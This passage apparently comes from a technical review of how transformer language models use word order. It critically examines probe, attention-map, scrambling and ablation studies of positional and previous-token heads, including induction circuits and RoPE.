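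These are small departures from equal attention, but the averaging may hide a stronger effect. Suppose one of a layer's twelve heads gives 0.9 of its attention to the subject and none to the distractor, while the other eleven give 0.3 to each. The averages are 0.35 and 0.275, the subject's share is 56%, and the score is 0.84. A layer with one head that gives the distractor no attention could therefore score about the same as a layer in which every head attends slightly more to the subject.

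Lin and colleagues read the scores as evidence that attention is sensitive to grammatical structure. The distractor is right next to the verb in all four sentences, so a general tendency to attend more to neighbouring words would push the scores above 1, and some other influence must be counteracting it. But the subject is also the first noun phrase in all four, so a head that attends more to early words would lower the scores even if it were insensitive to grammar.

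The confusion score fell with depth overall but rose at layer 4. Lin and colleagues call the coincidence with the position probe's results striking but don't settle how the two are connected. The heads in layer 4 compute their weights from the output of layer 3, where the probe could still recover position almost perfectly, so a loss of position information doesn't account for the rise.

The two measurements also concern different properties, since the probe tests whether a token's position in the sentence can be read from its vector, while the confusion score compares how much attention two noun phrases get. A layer could have perfectly readable positions and a score of 1, or no readable positions and a score of 0. With only 12 layers, the fact that both changes occur at the same layer is weak evidence that they are related.

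Another of their probes separates order from structure better. They trained it to find the main auxiliary verb, using only sentences in which this was also the first auxiliary, such as "the cat will sleep". Then they tested it on sentences like "the cat that can meow will sleep". A probe that had learned to pick the first auxiliary would choose "can", but beyond layer 5 the probe chose "will" more than 85% of the time. In a similar test for subjects, however, the larger version of BERT did worse than chance.

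### Scrambled sentences and the trees in attention maps

The conclusion of *Shaking Syntactic Trees on the Sesame Street* (Taktasheva, Mikhailov and Artemova, 2021) seems to contradict the idea that position directs attention. The paper studies multilingual BERT and the encoder of M-BART, a model trained partly to restore shuffled text, in English, Swedish and Russian.

Taktasheva and colleagues treated the weights in each attention map as the strengths of links between words, extracted the strongest tree that connects all the words, and counted how many of its links were grammatically correct. Then they scrambled the sentences and repeated the procedure. Reordering words within a phrase or moving whole clauses hardly made the trees worse, but shuffling all the words did. Setting the position embeddings to zero or to random values also made little difference. They conclude that the models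 "barely use" positional information to build syntactic trees.

They suggest that moving phrases and clauses leaves most of the local order intact. Their own examples allow a rough check of this.

| Scrambling | Result | Neighbouring pairs that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Within a phrase | He did not go school to yesterday | 3 of 6 |
| Whole clauses | That she has been resurrected he manages to tell her | 8 of 9 |
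| All words | Wanted London go she to to | 0 of 5 |

If a head always attends to the previous word, moving the clause changes only one of its links. A tree built entirely from such heads would change very little under this scrambling, so a tree's stability here is not evidence against a positional explanation. The phrase example loses half its adjacent word pairs because it is short. The same swap in a 13-word sentence would break only about a quarter of the pairs. Local order therefore explains the results of the mild scramblings reasonably well.

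When Taktasheva and colleagues zeroed the position embeddings, scrambling a sentence barely changed the tree extracted from the encoder's attention map. The architecture guarantees this result. Without positions, scrambling only rearranges the attention map, so the original and scrambled sentences must give the same tree, however good or bad it is. A better test would compare the trees of ordinary sentences with and without the embeddings.

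By the same argument, the full shuffle is evidence that the trees depend on position. If they depended only on the words, shuffling all the words would do no harm either. Taktasheva and colleagues also measured directly how much the attention weights change when the text is scrambled, and found that they changed less after the position embeddings were removed. So the intact embeddings do influence attention.

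The share of correct links was low to begin with, ranging from 0.20 to 0.42, so the trees had little room to get worse. A random tree over n words contains any particular link with probability 2/n, because it uses n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. For the average sentence lengths of the three English datasets, this probability is 0.16, 0.10 and 0.18, and multilingual BERT scored about twice as high on each. In the sentences that Vig and Belinkov used, 42% of adjacent tokens were grammatically related, so linking every word to the next might well have scored higher than the attention maps.

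### When the words mislead

Local scrambling had a much larger effect in a study that used probes. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, trained a small neural network to tell subjects from objects using the vectors of BERT and GPT-2. In most sentences, such as "the chef chopped the onion", the words alone show which noun is the subject. The researchers therefore looked separately at nouns in unexpected roles, and swapped subjects and objects to get sentences like "the onion chopped the chef".

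The probe did well in every layer when nouns had their usual roles. When a noun had an unexpected role, the probe followed the word's meaning in the early layers and got the role right only in later ones. An average over all sentences would have hidden this because the usual roles are so common. The swapped pairs contain the same words, so when the probe distinguishes "onion" as subject from "onion" as object, the difference must come from word order.

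Papadimitriou and colleagues then trained and tested the probe on sentences in which no word had moved more than two places. Its accuracy fell to near chance on unexpected nouns but stayed about the same on ordinary ones. They infer that a noun's role depends on exact word order, not just on whether the noun comes early or late. This is plausible, but moving words two places can reverse the order of a subject and its object. In "the onion chopped the chef", "onion" could move from second to fourth place and "chef" from fifth to third. Some of the loss may therefore come from sentences in which the subject and object had switched order.

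The two studies of scrambling use different methods, but their choice of sentences probably matters more. Taktasheva and colleagues averaged over ordinary sentences, where grammar, word meaning and local order mostly agree. Sentences like "the onion chopped the chef" would make their attention test more informative too, because trees that follow word meaning would then be wrong.

### Position that only one method finds

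A probe can find position information in a decoder without position encodings even when its attention maps show none. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* tested an untrained decoder of this kind on random vectors. The decoder's attention was almost perfectly even, so it had no positional heads in any useful sense, but a probe could still estimate which of 512 positions a token held, and its estimates improved with each additional layer.

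The causal mask limits the token at position m to the first m tokens, so with even attention it gets the average of m value vectors. If the entries of these vectors are independent with a variance of 1, the average has a variance of 1/m, so later tokens get outputs with smaller entries.

| Position | 4 | 5 | 400 | 401 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the average | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.00250 | 0.00249 |

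In a decoder, the differences in variance between positions shrink quickly as the text goes on, which explains why probes have more trouble with later positions. The only sign of these differences in the attention map is the empty triangle above the diagonal, which every decoder has. In an encoder, every token averages over the whole text, so the variance is the same everywhere and can't be used to tell positions apart.

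This model had learned nothing, so it can't have been using position. A trained model may not need position much either. In *Word Order Matters When You Increase Masking*, Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) trained encoders with and without position embeddings on an artificial language. When one word was blanked out per sentence, both kinds predicted it about equally well, and the embeddings became important only as the researchers blanked out more words. So how much a model needs position depends partly on how much of the sentence it has to fill in.

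RoPE can produce the opposite disagreement. In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) trained two six-layer encoders with different position encodings and used linear probes to recover each token's position, both in a 512-token text and within its own sentence. The table shows the probes' R².

| Model | In the text: layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | In the sentence: layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 |
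|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned position vectors | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| RoPE | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

With RoPE, position can direct attention without leaving much of a trace in the token vectors, so the first probe alone can't show that the RoPE model has little information about order. The RoPE model was also slightly better than the other model at finding answers in a text, with an F1 score of 0.86 against 0.82. Position within the sentence was about equally readable in both models, so probe results also depend on which kind of position is being probed.

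### How much a second finding adds

Suppose there is a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, that a certain model has learned normal English word order. All the numbers in this example are invented. A probe succeeds with 80% of the models that have learned the order and 20% of those that have not. The likelihood ratio is 80/20 = 4, so a success multiplies the odds by 4. An attention map shows a preference for neighbouring words in 63% of the models that have learned the order and 21% of those that have not, a likelihood ratio of 3.

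If the two findings are independent, the ratios multiply:

odds = 1/4 × 4 × 3 = 3

That is a probability of 75%. The two results are independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, knowing the probe's result wouldn't help us predict what the map will show. If they aren't independent, the second ratio has to be the one that applies after the probe has succeeded.

Now suppose that both findings merely reflect the presence of position embeddings. Of the models for which the claim is true, 80% have them, compared with 20% of the others. The probe succeeds whenever a model has embeddings and never otherwise. The map shows a preference for neighbours in 77% of models with embeddings and 7% of models without. This gives the same overall figures as before:

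claim true: 0.8 × 0.77 + 0.2 × 0.07 = 0.63

claim false: 0.2 × 0.77 + 0.8 × 0.07 = 0.21

Taken separately, each finding supports the claim as strongly as it did in the independent case. But once the probe has succeeded, we know that the model has position embeddings, and the map shows the preference in 77% of such cases whether or not the claim is true, so the second ratio is 77/77 = 1.

| Relation between the findings | Second ratio | Combined ratio | Probability of the claim |
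|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 | 12 | 75% |
| Partly the same cause | 1.5 | 6 | 60% |
| Entirely the same cause | 1 | 4 | 50% |

In real tests the second ratio would rarely be exactly 1, so the map might add a little evidence. But researchers usually know whether a model has position embeddings before they run any test, so that knowledge belongs in the starting odds, and in this example even the probe then adds no evidence. Shuffled RoBERTa is a similar case, since the embeddings alone could explain much of what the probes found.

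### Rules for agreement and disagreement

When a probe and an attention map both support a claim about how a model uses word order, researchers should check whether both methods would also support it in a model for which it is false. They can test this on an untrained copy of the model and on a copy trained on text with its words shuffled, which shows what training adds even when there is no order to learn. If both methods also give positive results in these copies, their agreement shows only that position information is available to the model.

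Attention maps and probes should also be compared on the same property at the same point in the model. For a head in layer 4, the probe should use the vectors that leave layer 3. If the head attends mostly to the previous token, the probe should test for relative position or for which of two words comes first. Some of the test sentences should be ones where word meaning and word order suggest different answers. If the two methods agree under these conditions, this supports the claim that position is readable at that layer and directs attention there. Interventions are needed to test whether the model's output depends on it.

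A negative result is also evidence. In the invented example, the map shows no preference in 37% of the models for which the claim is true and 79% of the others, a ratio of about 0.47. If the probe succeeds and the map shows no preference, the combined ratio is 4 × 0.47 ≈ 1.9 (assuming independence), and the probability that the claim is true rises from 20% to about 32%. If the probe fails and the map shows a preference, the combined ratio is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and the probability falls to about 16%. But these ratios vary with the architecture, so the two kinds of disagreement need separate treatment.

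A probe may find position at a layer where the attention map shows no positional pattern. In a model with added position vectors, the probe may simply be detecting input carried along the direct path, and in a decoder the position information may come from the mask. Researchers can safely conclude that position is available at that layer, but not that the model ignores it. Before concluding that the model ignores position, they should check each head separately, and they should also consider that value vectors can carry position.

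The map may instead show a positional pattern while the probe finds nothing. In an encoder with RoPE, a failed probe for absolute position is expected, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it barely weakens the evidence from the map. If the pattern keeps its offset when the words change places, position directs that head's attention, even though the probe failed. In a model with learned position vectors, the same combination would be more surprising, at least in the early layers, where such vectors are normally easy to read. There it makes sense to suspect the probe first, because it may have been trained on too few examples or for the wrong kind of position.

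## What changes when positional heads are removed or altered

Voita and colleagues called a head positional if its largest weight fell on the same offset at least 90% of the time. They also tested how many heads a translation model needs by multiplying the output of each of the encoder's 48 heads by a gate, where 1 leaves the head unchanged and 0 removes it. They then continued training an already trained English–Russian model with a penalty on open gates, so a gate stayed open only if its head reduced the model's loss by more than the penalty.

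BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. On film subtitles, reducing the encoder to 4 heads lowered the BLEU score by only 0.25 points. On a harder dataset with longer sentences, 10 heads were enough to stay within 0.15 points of the full model. The positional and grammatical heads were the last to be removed.

The encoder kept learning while it lost heads, and some positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well. The experiment therefore shows which heads training preserves when few can remain, but not what the original model would have lost if the others were switched off without further training.

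### Heads with fixed patterns

*Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann, 2020) replaced seven of the eight heads in each encoder layer with fixed attention patterns that depend only on position. Three of these give a weight of 1 to the current, previous and next token, respectively. Another covers the earlier context, with weights that grow with the cube of the position. For the sixth token, for example, the fourth token gets a weight of 0.64, and the third, second and first get 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01.

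With six encoder and six decoder layers, English–German translation scored 24.63 with the fixed heads and 25.02 with learned ones. On four small datasets, the fixed heads scored 1.2 to 3.0 points higher, presumably because the model did not have to learn the patterns from so little data. Fixing the eighth head too made almost no difference (24.64 for English–German). With all eight heads fixed, the encoder's attention maps are the same for every sentence of a given length, so all information about particular words must pass through the value vectors, the direct path and the feed-forward networks.

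Raganato and colleagues then disabled one pattern at a time in all layers of the trained models. The table shows the change in BLEU.

| Disabled head | English–German | German–English | English–Vietnamese | Vietnamese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current word | +0.12 | −0.04 | +0.16 | −0.05 |
| Previous word | −3.05 | −3.26 | −2.71 | −3.04 |
| Next word | −2.08 | −1.36 | −1.35 | −2.15 |
| Earlier context | −1.42 | −2.85 | −2.82 | −3.09 |
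| Learned head | −0.58 | −0.78 | −0.18 | +0.36 |

The heads that attend to the current word and the previous word have equally sharp attention maps, but only the one that attends to the previous word matters to the translation. This makes it less surprising that nobody has found a use for the heads in Gemma in which every token attends to itself.

The losses also overstate how much a translation model needs a previous-word head, because a model that has learned to rely on a head can lose far more without it than a model that never had it. Raganato and colleagues trained another model with a single learned head per layer and none of the fixed ones. It scored 23.87 for English–German, only 0.76 below the model with all seven fixed heads, whereas disabling the previous-word head after training lowered the score by 3.05.

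### Why copying needs previous-token heads

In language models, the best-understood use of previous-token heads is induction, the copying of earlier sequences. If a text contains "dog bites" and later "dog" again, an induction head raises the probability that "bites" comes next. This takes two heads in different layers:

1. At the first "bites", a previous-token head attends to "dog" and adds information about it to the vector for "bites".
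2. At the second "dog", an induction head's query matches keys that contain "preceded by dog". The head attends to "bites", and its output makes "bites" more likely as the next word.

Without the first step, the key at "bites" would have no connection to "dog". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses the term K-composition for this kind of link, in which one head's output feeds into the keys of a later head.

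Researchers detect induction heads by repeating a sequence of tokens and averaging the attention weight that each token in the second copy gives to the token after its first occurrence. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses 1,000 tokens repeated once, so the token after the first occurrence is always at offset −999. An induction head finds that token by matching content, but it would look positional in a histogram of offsets.

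Removing induction heads stops copying in some models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the outputs of all induction heads to zero. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then predicted artificial sequences at chance level, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance.

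Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, removed the previous-token heads instead. The test used 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. In each sequence, a random pair of tokens appeared once, the first token of the pair appeared again at the end, and the model had to predict the second. Xu removed every head that attended mainly to the previous token and gave it at least 100 times the average weight it gave other tokens. In a sequence of this length, a weight of about 0.28 meets that threshold.

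| Model | Heads removed | Correct before | Correct after | Correct after removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 8 | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 9 | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 8 | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

Copying almost disappeared in each model, as the account of induction predicts, and the evidence is clearest for Pythia. But the models were already poor at this test, and OLMo's 1% amounts to 20 correct answers. In OLMoE, removing random heads also eliminated most of the copying. Xu reports identical control figures for a separate experiment that removed only three or four induction heads, so the controls may have removed fewer heads than the test did.

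Removing previous-token heads one at a time had much less effect. In a GPT-2-style model that answered 16.1% of the sequences correctly, removing any one of three previous-token heads lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, while removing an induction head lowered it by 5 to 10 points. None of the three was the model's strongest previous-token head.

### Removing only the rotation

Setting a head's output to zero removes everything it passes on. In July 2026, Li used a more selective ablation, removing only the part of a head's scores that distinguishes earlier from later tokens.

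With RoPE, each pair of numbers contributes a wave to the score. A wave with its crest at offset −1 splits into a cosine and a sine:

cos(θ(d + 1)) = cos θ · cos(θd) − sin θ · sin(θd)

Here d is the offset and θ is the pair's speed of rotation. The cosine term is the same at offsets −1 and +1, so only the sine term differs between the two directions. Li removes the sine term. In the earlier example of a pair that turns 1 radian per token, with scores multiplied by 10, the fourth token gave 98% of its weight to the third. Without the sine term, the fourth token gives 8% to the third and 92% to itself.

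Li applied this to every head in three models, one head at a time, and measured the loss on repeated random sequences, where a low loss means good copying. The table shows the head with the largest effect in each model.

| Model | Layer, head | Rank as previous-token head | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 5, 2 | 1 of 384 | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 1, 11 | 1 of 384 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
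| Llama 3 8B | 14, 26 | 2 of 1,024 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

The Llama head is one of those whose previous-token line Cheng and colleagues had nearly erased by stopping some fast pairs from rotating. In these models, attention maps were a good guide to which head would matter most, but they did not reliably show whether other heads mattered. Li found almost no effect from altering any one of the other heads that gave more than half their weight to the previous token. These included Llama's top-ranked previous-token head, which is in layer 0. Li considers this head too early to feed the induction heads, although the direct path could carry its output to later layers.

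Heads in GPT-2 have no rotation to remove, so Li instead kept only the symmetric part of the matrix that scores pairs of vectors, which means that swapping the two vectors leaves the score unchanged. Doing this to head 11 in layer 4, the most regular previous-token head, raised the loss on copying random tokens by about half. On ordinary text, the same ablation raised the loss by at most 0.02 for any head in the model. Li did not ablate heads in models with ALiBi, so these experiments don't compare all the position encodings in the study.

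Li also trained two-layer models from scratch on a copying task while penalising the sine part until it disappeared. The models still learned to copy, though they took about 1.4 times as long, and they still developed a head that attended mainly to the previous token. In models with learned position vectors, forcing the scoring matrix to be symmetric raised the training time from 600 to 1,740 steps, but these models also learned to copy. Li concludes that a trained model may depend on a mechanism even if it could have learned the task without it. The translation models with a single learned head are consistent with this conclusion.

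The usual attention pattern may not be necessary either. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a model that was penalised during training for the typical induction pattern but still learned to copy, by attending to positions one place away from the usual ones. Searching its attention maps only for the standard pattern would have missed this mechanism.

### Shifting attention towards function words

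Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, left all the heads in place and changed where they attend. They first measured how attention falls with distance, averaging over all layers and heads. The table shows the mean attention weight on a token at several distances. For Llama and OPT, the paper reports the result at distance 100 as a percentage change from distance 5, which is converted to a weight here.

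| Distance | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 1B | OPT 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0184 | 0.0110 | 0.0113 |
| 10 | 0.0089 | 0.0061 | 0.0070 |
| 20 | 0.0045 | 0.0037 | 0.0048 |
| 50 | 0.0019 | 0.0016 | 0.0024 |
| 80 | 0.0015 | 0.0011 | 0.0021 |
| 100 | 0.0156 | 0.0403 | 0.0291 |

Attention fell steeply up to a distance of about 40 or 50 tokens and then levelled off. A larger Llama model with 3 billion parameters followed the same general pattern. Dangal and Shakya acknowledge that some of the decline is arithmetic, because attention from tokens further into a text is divided among more tokens.

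The jump at distance 100 comes from the attention sink, because for a token 100 places after the start, the token at that distance is the first one in the text. Dangal and Shakya left this distance out of their analysis. The size of the jump suggests that their sample contained many tokens exactly 100 places after the start. If the first token received a weight of 0.6, such tokens would have to make up about 7% of the sample to raise Llama's average to 0.04.

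Dangal and Shakya suspected that function words (here articles, prepositions and punctuation marks) help carry information across a sentence. To test this, they added a constant δ to the score of every function word before softmax, in all heads and layers. With the largest constant, δ = 2, mean attention to function words rose by 16% in OPT and 24% in the smaller Llama model.

That is a modest rise for such a large constant. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by e², or 7.4. If function words hold a share s of a row, the weight of each one grows by the factor

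e² / (1 − s + s e²)

With s = 0.2, the weight would more than triple. A rise of only 16% to 24% would require function words to already hold about 80% of the attention. The average over heads may hide large differences, but the paper doesn't explain why the rise was so small.

| Model | Position encoding | Runs | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Learned vectors | 10 | None |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RoPE | 2 | None |
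| Llama 3.2 3B | RoPE | 2 | Worse, by up to 5.0 points |
| OPT 1.3B | Learned vectors | 5 | Better by up to 2.8 points at short distances, worse by up to 1.5 at longer ones |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that the average attention over a distance mostly describes a model's processing and does not determine how well the model uses its context. They present this as extending the 2019 dispute over attention as explanation to language models.

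The experiment is too limited to establish this. The result for the larger Llama model comes from two runs, and Dangal and Shakya call it preliminary. They confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens, but many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90 tokens, where the shift may have been smaller. It is also unclear what they measured, because they report changes in "degradation" without defining it for this experiment, and elsewhere they use the word for both falling attention and worsening predictions.

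Using the same constant in every head also has little effect on sharp positional heads. Suppose a head gives 0.94 of its attention to the previous token and 0.02 to each of three others, one of which is a function word. With δ = 2, the function word gets 0.13 and the previous token still gets 0.83. The test therefore leaves most of what such a head does intact, so null results are weak evidence about whether the head matters.

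A further experiment tested whether models could retrieve a name from one of four similar facts, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. With the fact 80 tokens back, GPT-2 ranked the right name first among the four in 10.0% of cases, Llama 1B in 58.5% and OPT in 84.0%. This order matches what the attention measurements predict, since attention fell most steeply in GPT-2 and least steeply in OPT, although Dangal and Shakya consider the result the opposite of the prediction. Three models are too few to show a relationship, however, and GPT-2 scored below chance at every distance. Llama and OPT also retrieved facts more accurately from 80 tokens back than from 10, although attention was much lower at 80, which is a better argument against a simple link between attention and retrieval. That comparison is uncertain too, because the spacing between the facts changed with the distance.

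Inserting new function words had a clearer effect than drawing attention to existing ones. When Dangal and Shakya put commas between neighbouring content words, the probability of GPT-2's target word fell by 0.007 at a distance of 80, compared with 0.029 when they inserted random content words. They explain that a new comma gets its own vector, which can collect information from the context, whereas the constant only draws attention to existing vectors. This explanation is incomplete because a constant in the lower layers also changes the vectors in the higher ones. The random words also went into random places, so the comparison mixes the effect of the comma with the effect of its position.

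### Patching what a head passes on

*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) reports an intervention that did change word order in translation. French usually puts the adjective after the noun ("voiture verte", green car), while Dutch puts it before ("groene auto"). The researchers ran a model on a prompt to translate "the green car" into French, stopping just before the noun phrase. They replaced some of the model's internal vectors with those from a prompt to translate "the red chair" into Dutch. The model's next word shows which properties came from the Dutch prompt.

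In Llama 3 8B, replacing the output of a single early layer did not change the model's prediction, "voiture" (French for "car"). From layer 14, the most likely word was "verte" (French for "green"), which still fits the green car but follows Dutch word order, where the adjective comes before the noun. From layer 17 it was "groene", the Dutch word for "green", and from layer 19 it was "rode", the Dutch word for "red".

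This example is clearer than average. Across the language pairs tested for noun phrases, the probability of words that matched the other prompt only in their order rose by at most 0.10 in Aya Expanse, 0.09 in Llama and 0.02 in mGPT, a smaller multilingual model.

The researchers then patched single heads in the layer where the order seemed to switch. They divided each candidate word's probability by its average over patches of all the heads in that layer. In Llama and Aya, one head stood out, with ratios of up to about 3 to 5 for words in the new order and only a weak preference for the new language. In mGPT, several heads shared the effect, and the strongest also influenced the language.

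A ratio of 4 could describe a rise from 0.1% to 0.4%, so these ratios do not mean that one head reversed the order of the words. The paper describes the effect of a single head as small.

A second test separated word order from language more carefully. The researchers replaced a head's output during translation into one language, such as French, with its average output during translation into another. If the head affects order but not language, a patch from Vietnamese, which also puts the noun first, should change little, while a patch from German, which puts the adjective first, should shift the prediction towards adjectives. Overall, predictions changed more when the two languages had different word orders, most clearly in Llama and mGPT. The effect was weaker in Aya, and in both Aya and Llama it was absent when the original translation was into German.

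Attention maps alone could not have shown this. If a head gave 0.9 of its weight to the name of the target language in both prompts, its maps would look the same, but its outputs would differ because "French" and "Dutch" have different value vectors. Patching the head's output tests the combined effect of its weights and value vectors. Researchers can separate the two effects by patching only one of them.

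The heads in this study influence the order of the words the model is about to produce. They need not attend to any particular offset, so they are also not positional in the sense used so far.

### Why removing a head can mislead

Removing one head may change what other heads do. The best-known example comes from a GPT-2 task with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Some heads, called name movers, attend to the right name and copy it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined a backup for these heads, head 6 in layer 10. This backup head contributed 0.07 to the score of the right name over the wrong one in the intact model, and 0.21 after the main name movers were removed. Removing only the main heads would therefore understate how much they normally contribute.

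Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such reactions come from components that constantly work against others, like counterweights, rather than from repair. Suppose one head adds 3 to the score of the right answer and a counterweight subtracts half of whatever that head adds, so the net effect is 1.5. Removing the head also removes the counterweight's subtraction, so the score falls by only 1.5, as if something had made up for half the loss. In this GPT-2 task, seven of the ten heads they could test responded in proportion to the strength of the intervention, and all seven were counterweights.

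Comparing the intact model with one full removal cannot test for proportionality, because a straight line fits any two points. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from Pythia 410M one at a time. As it removed more heads, the backup heads contributed more and the heads that normally suppress copying became less active, so both kinds of reaction may occur in the same model. These studies concern heads that retrieve or copy words, so they do not show how far previous-token heads have backups.

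An ablation can also exaggerate a head's importance by giving later layers inputs unlike those they received in training. Suppose a head always adds about 5 to one entry of a token's vector, 5.2 when the previous word is "dog" and 4.8 when it is "man". Setting the head's output to zero removes the information about the previous word, but it also removes the 5 that later layers were trained to work with. Replacing the output with its average, 5.0, removes only the information. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own experiments, which set heads to zero, and recommends replacing outputs with their averages as a more faithful test.

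A large effect from removing a head doesn't show that the head matters more than other parts of the model. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing the strongest induction head from small models hurt copying more than removing random heads did, but removing the feed-forward network in the same layer had a similar or larger effect. The experiment supports the claim that the head contributes to copying, but not that attention contributes more than the feed-forward network.

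### What a null result supports

If removing a previous-token head doesn't change a model's output on a test, the output doesn't depend on that head as long as the others are intact. Other heads may carry the same information, as Xu found with four heads that helped a small model retrieve a code word from earlier in a text. Removing them one at a time lowered accuracy by 1, 4, 7 and 25 percentage points, or 37 in total, while removing all four together lowered it by 69, from 84% to 15%. Similarly, when Wang removed a group of heads that included all five known induction heads in GPT-2, the model's copying fell by 94.7%.

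Researchers who find no effect should therefore also remove all the previous-token heads together, and compare the result with removing the same number of other heads from the same layers. If the model still copies, some previous-token heads may be missing from the catalogue, or the model may copy in another way. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), models with a separate copying mechanism copied better than ordinary models, even though they had only 4 induction heads at a length of 128 tokens and the ordinary models had 13 to 15.

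The test must also be able to detect an effect. It should include sentences whose correct continuation changes when the words swap places, and the model should do well on them before the intervention. It helps to apply the same procedure to a head already known to matter, such as head 2 in layer 5 of Pythia 410M. If altering that head has no effect either, the problem is probably the test. If the intervention changes attention weights, researchers should confirm that the weights moved in the heads and at the distances they were testing.
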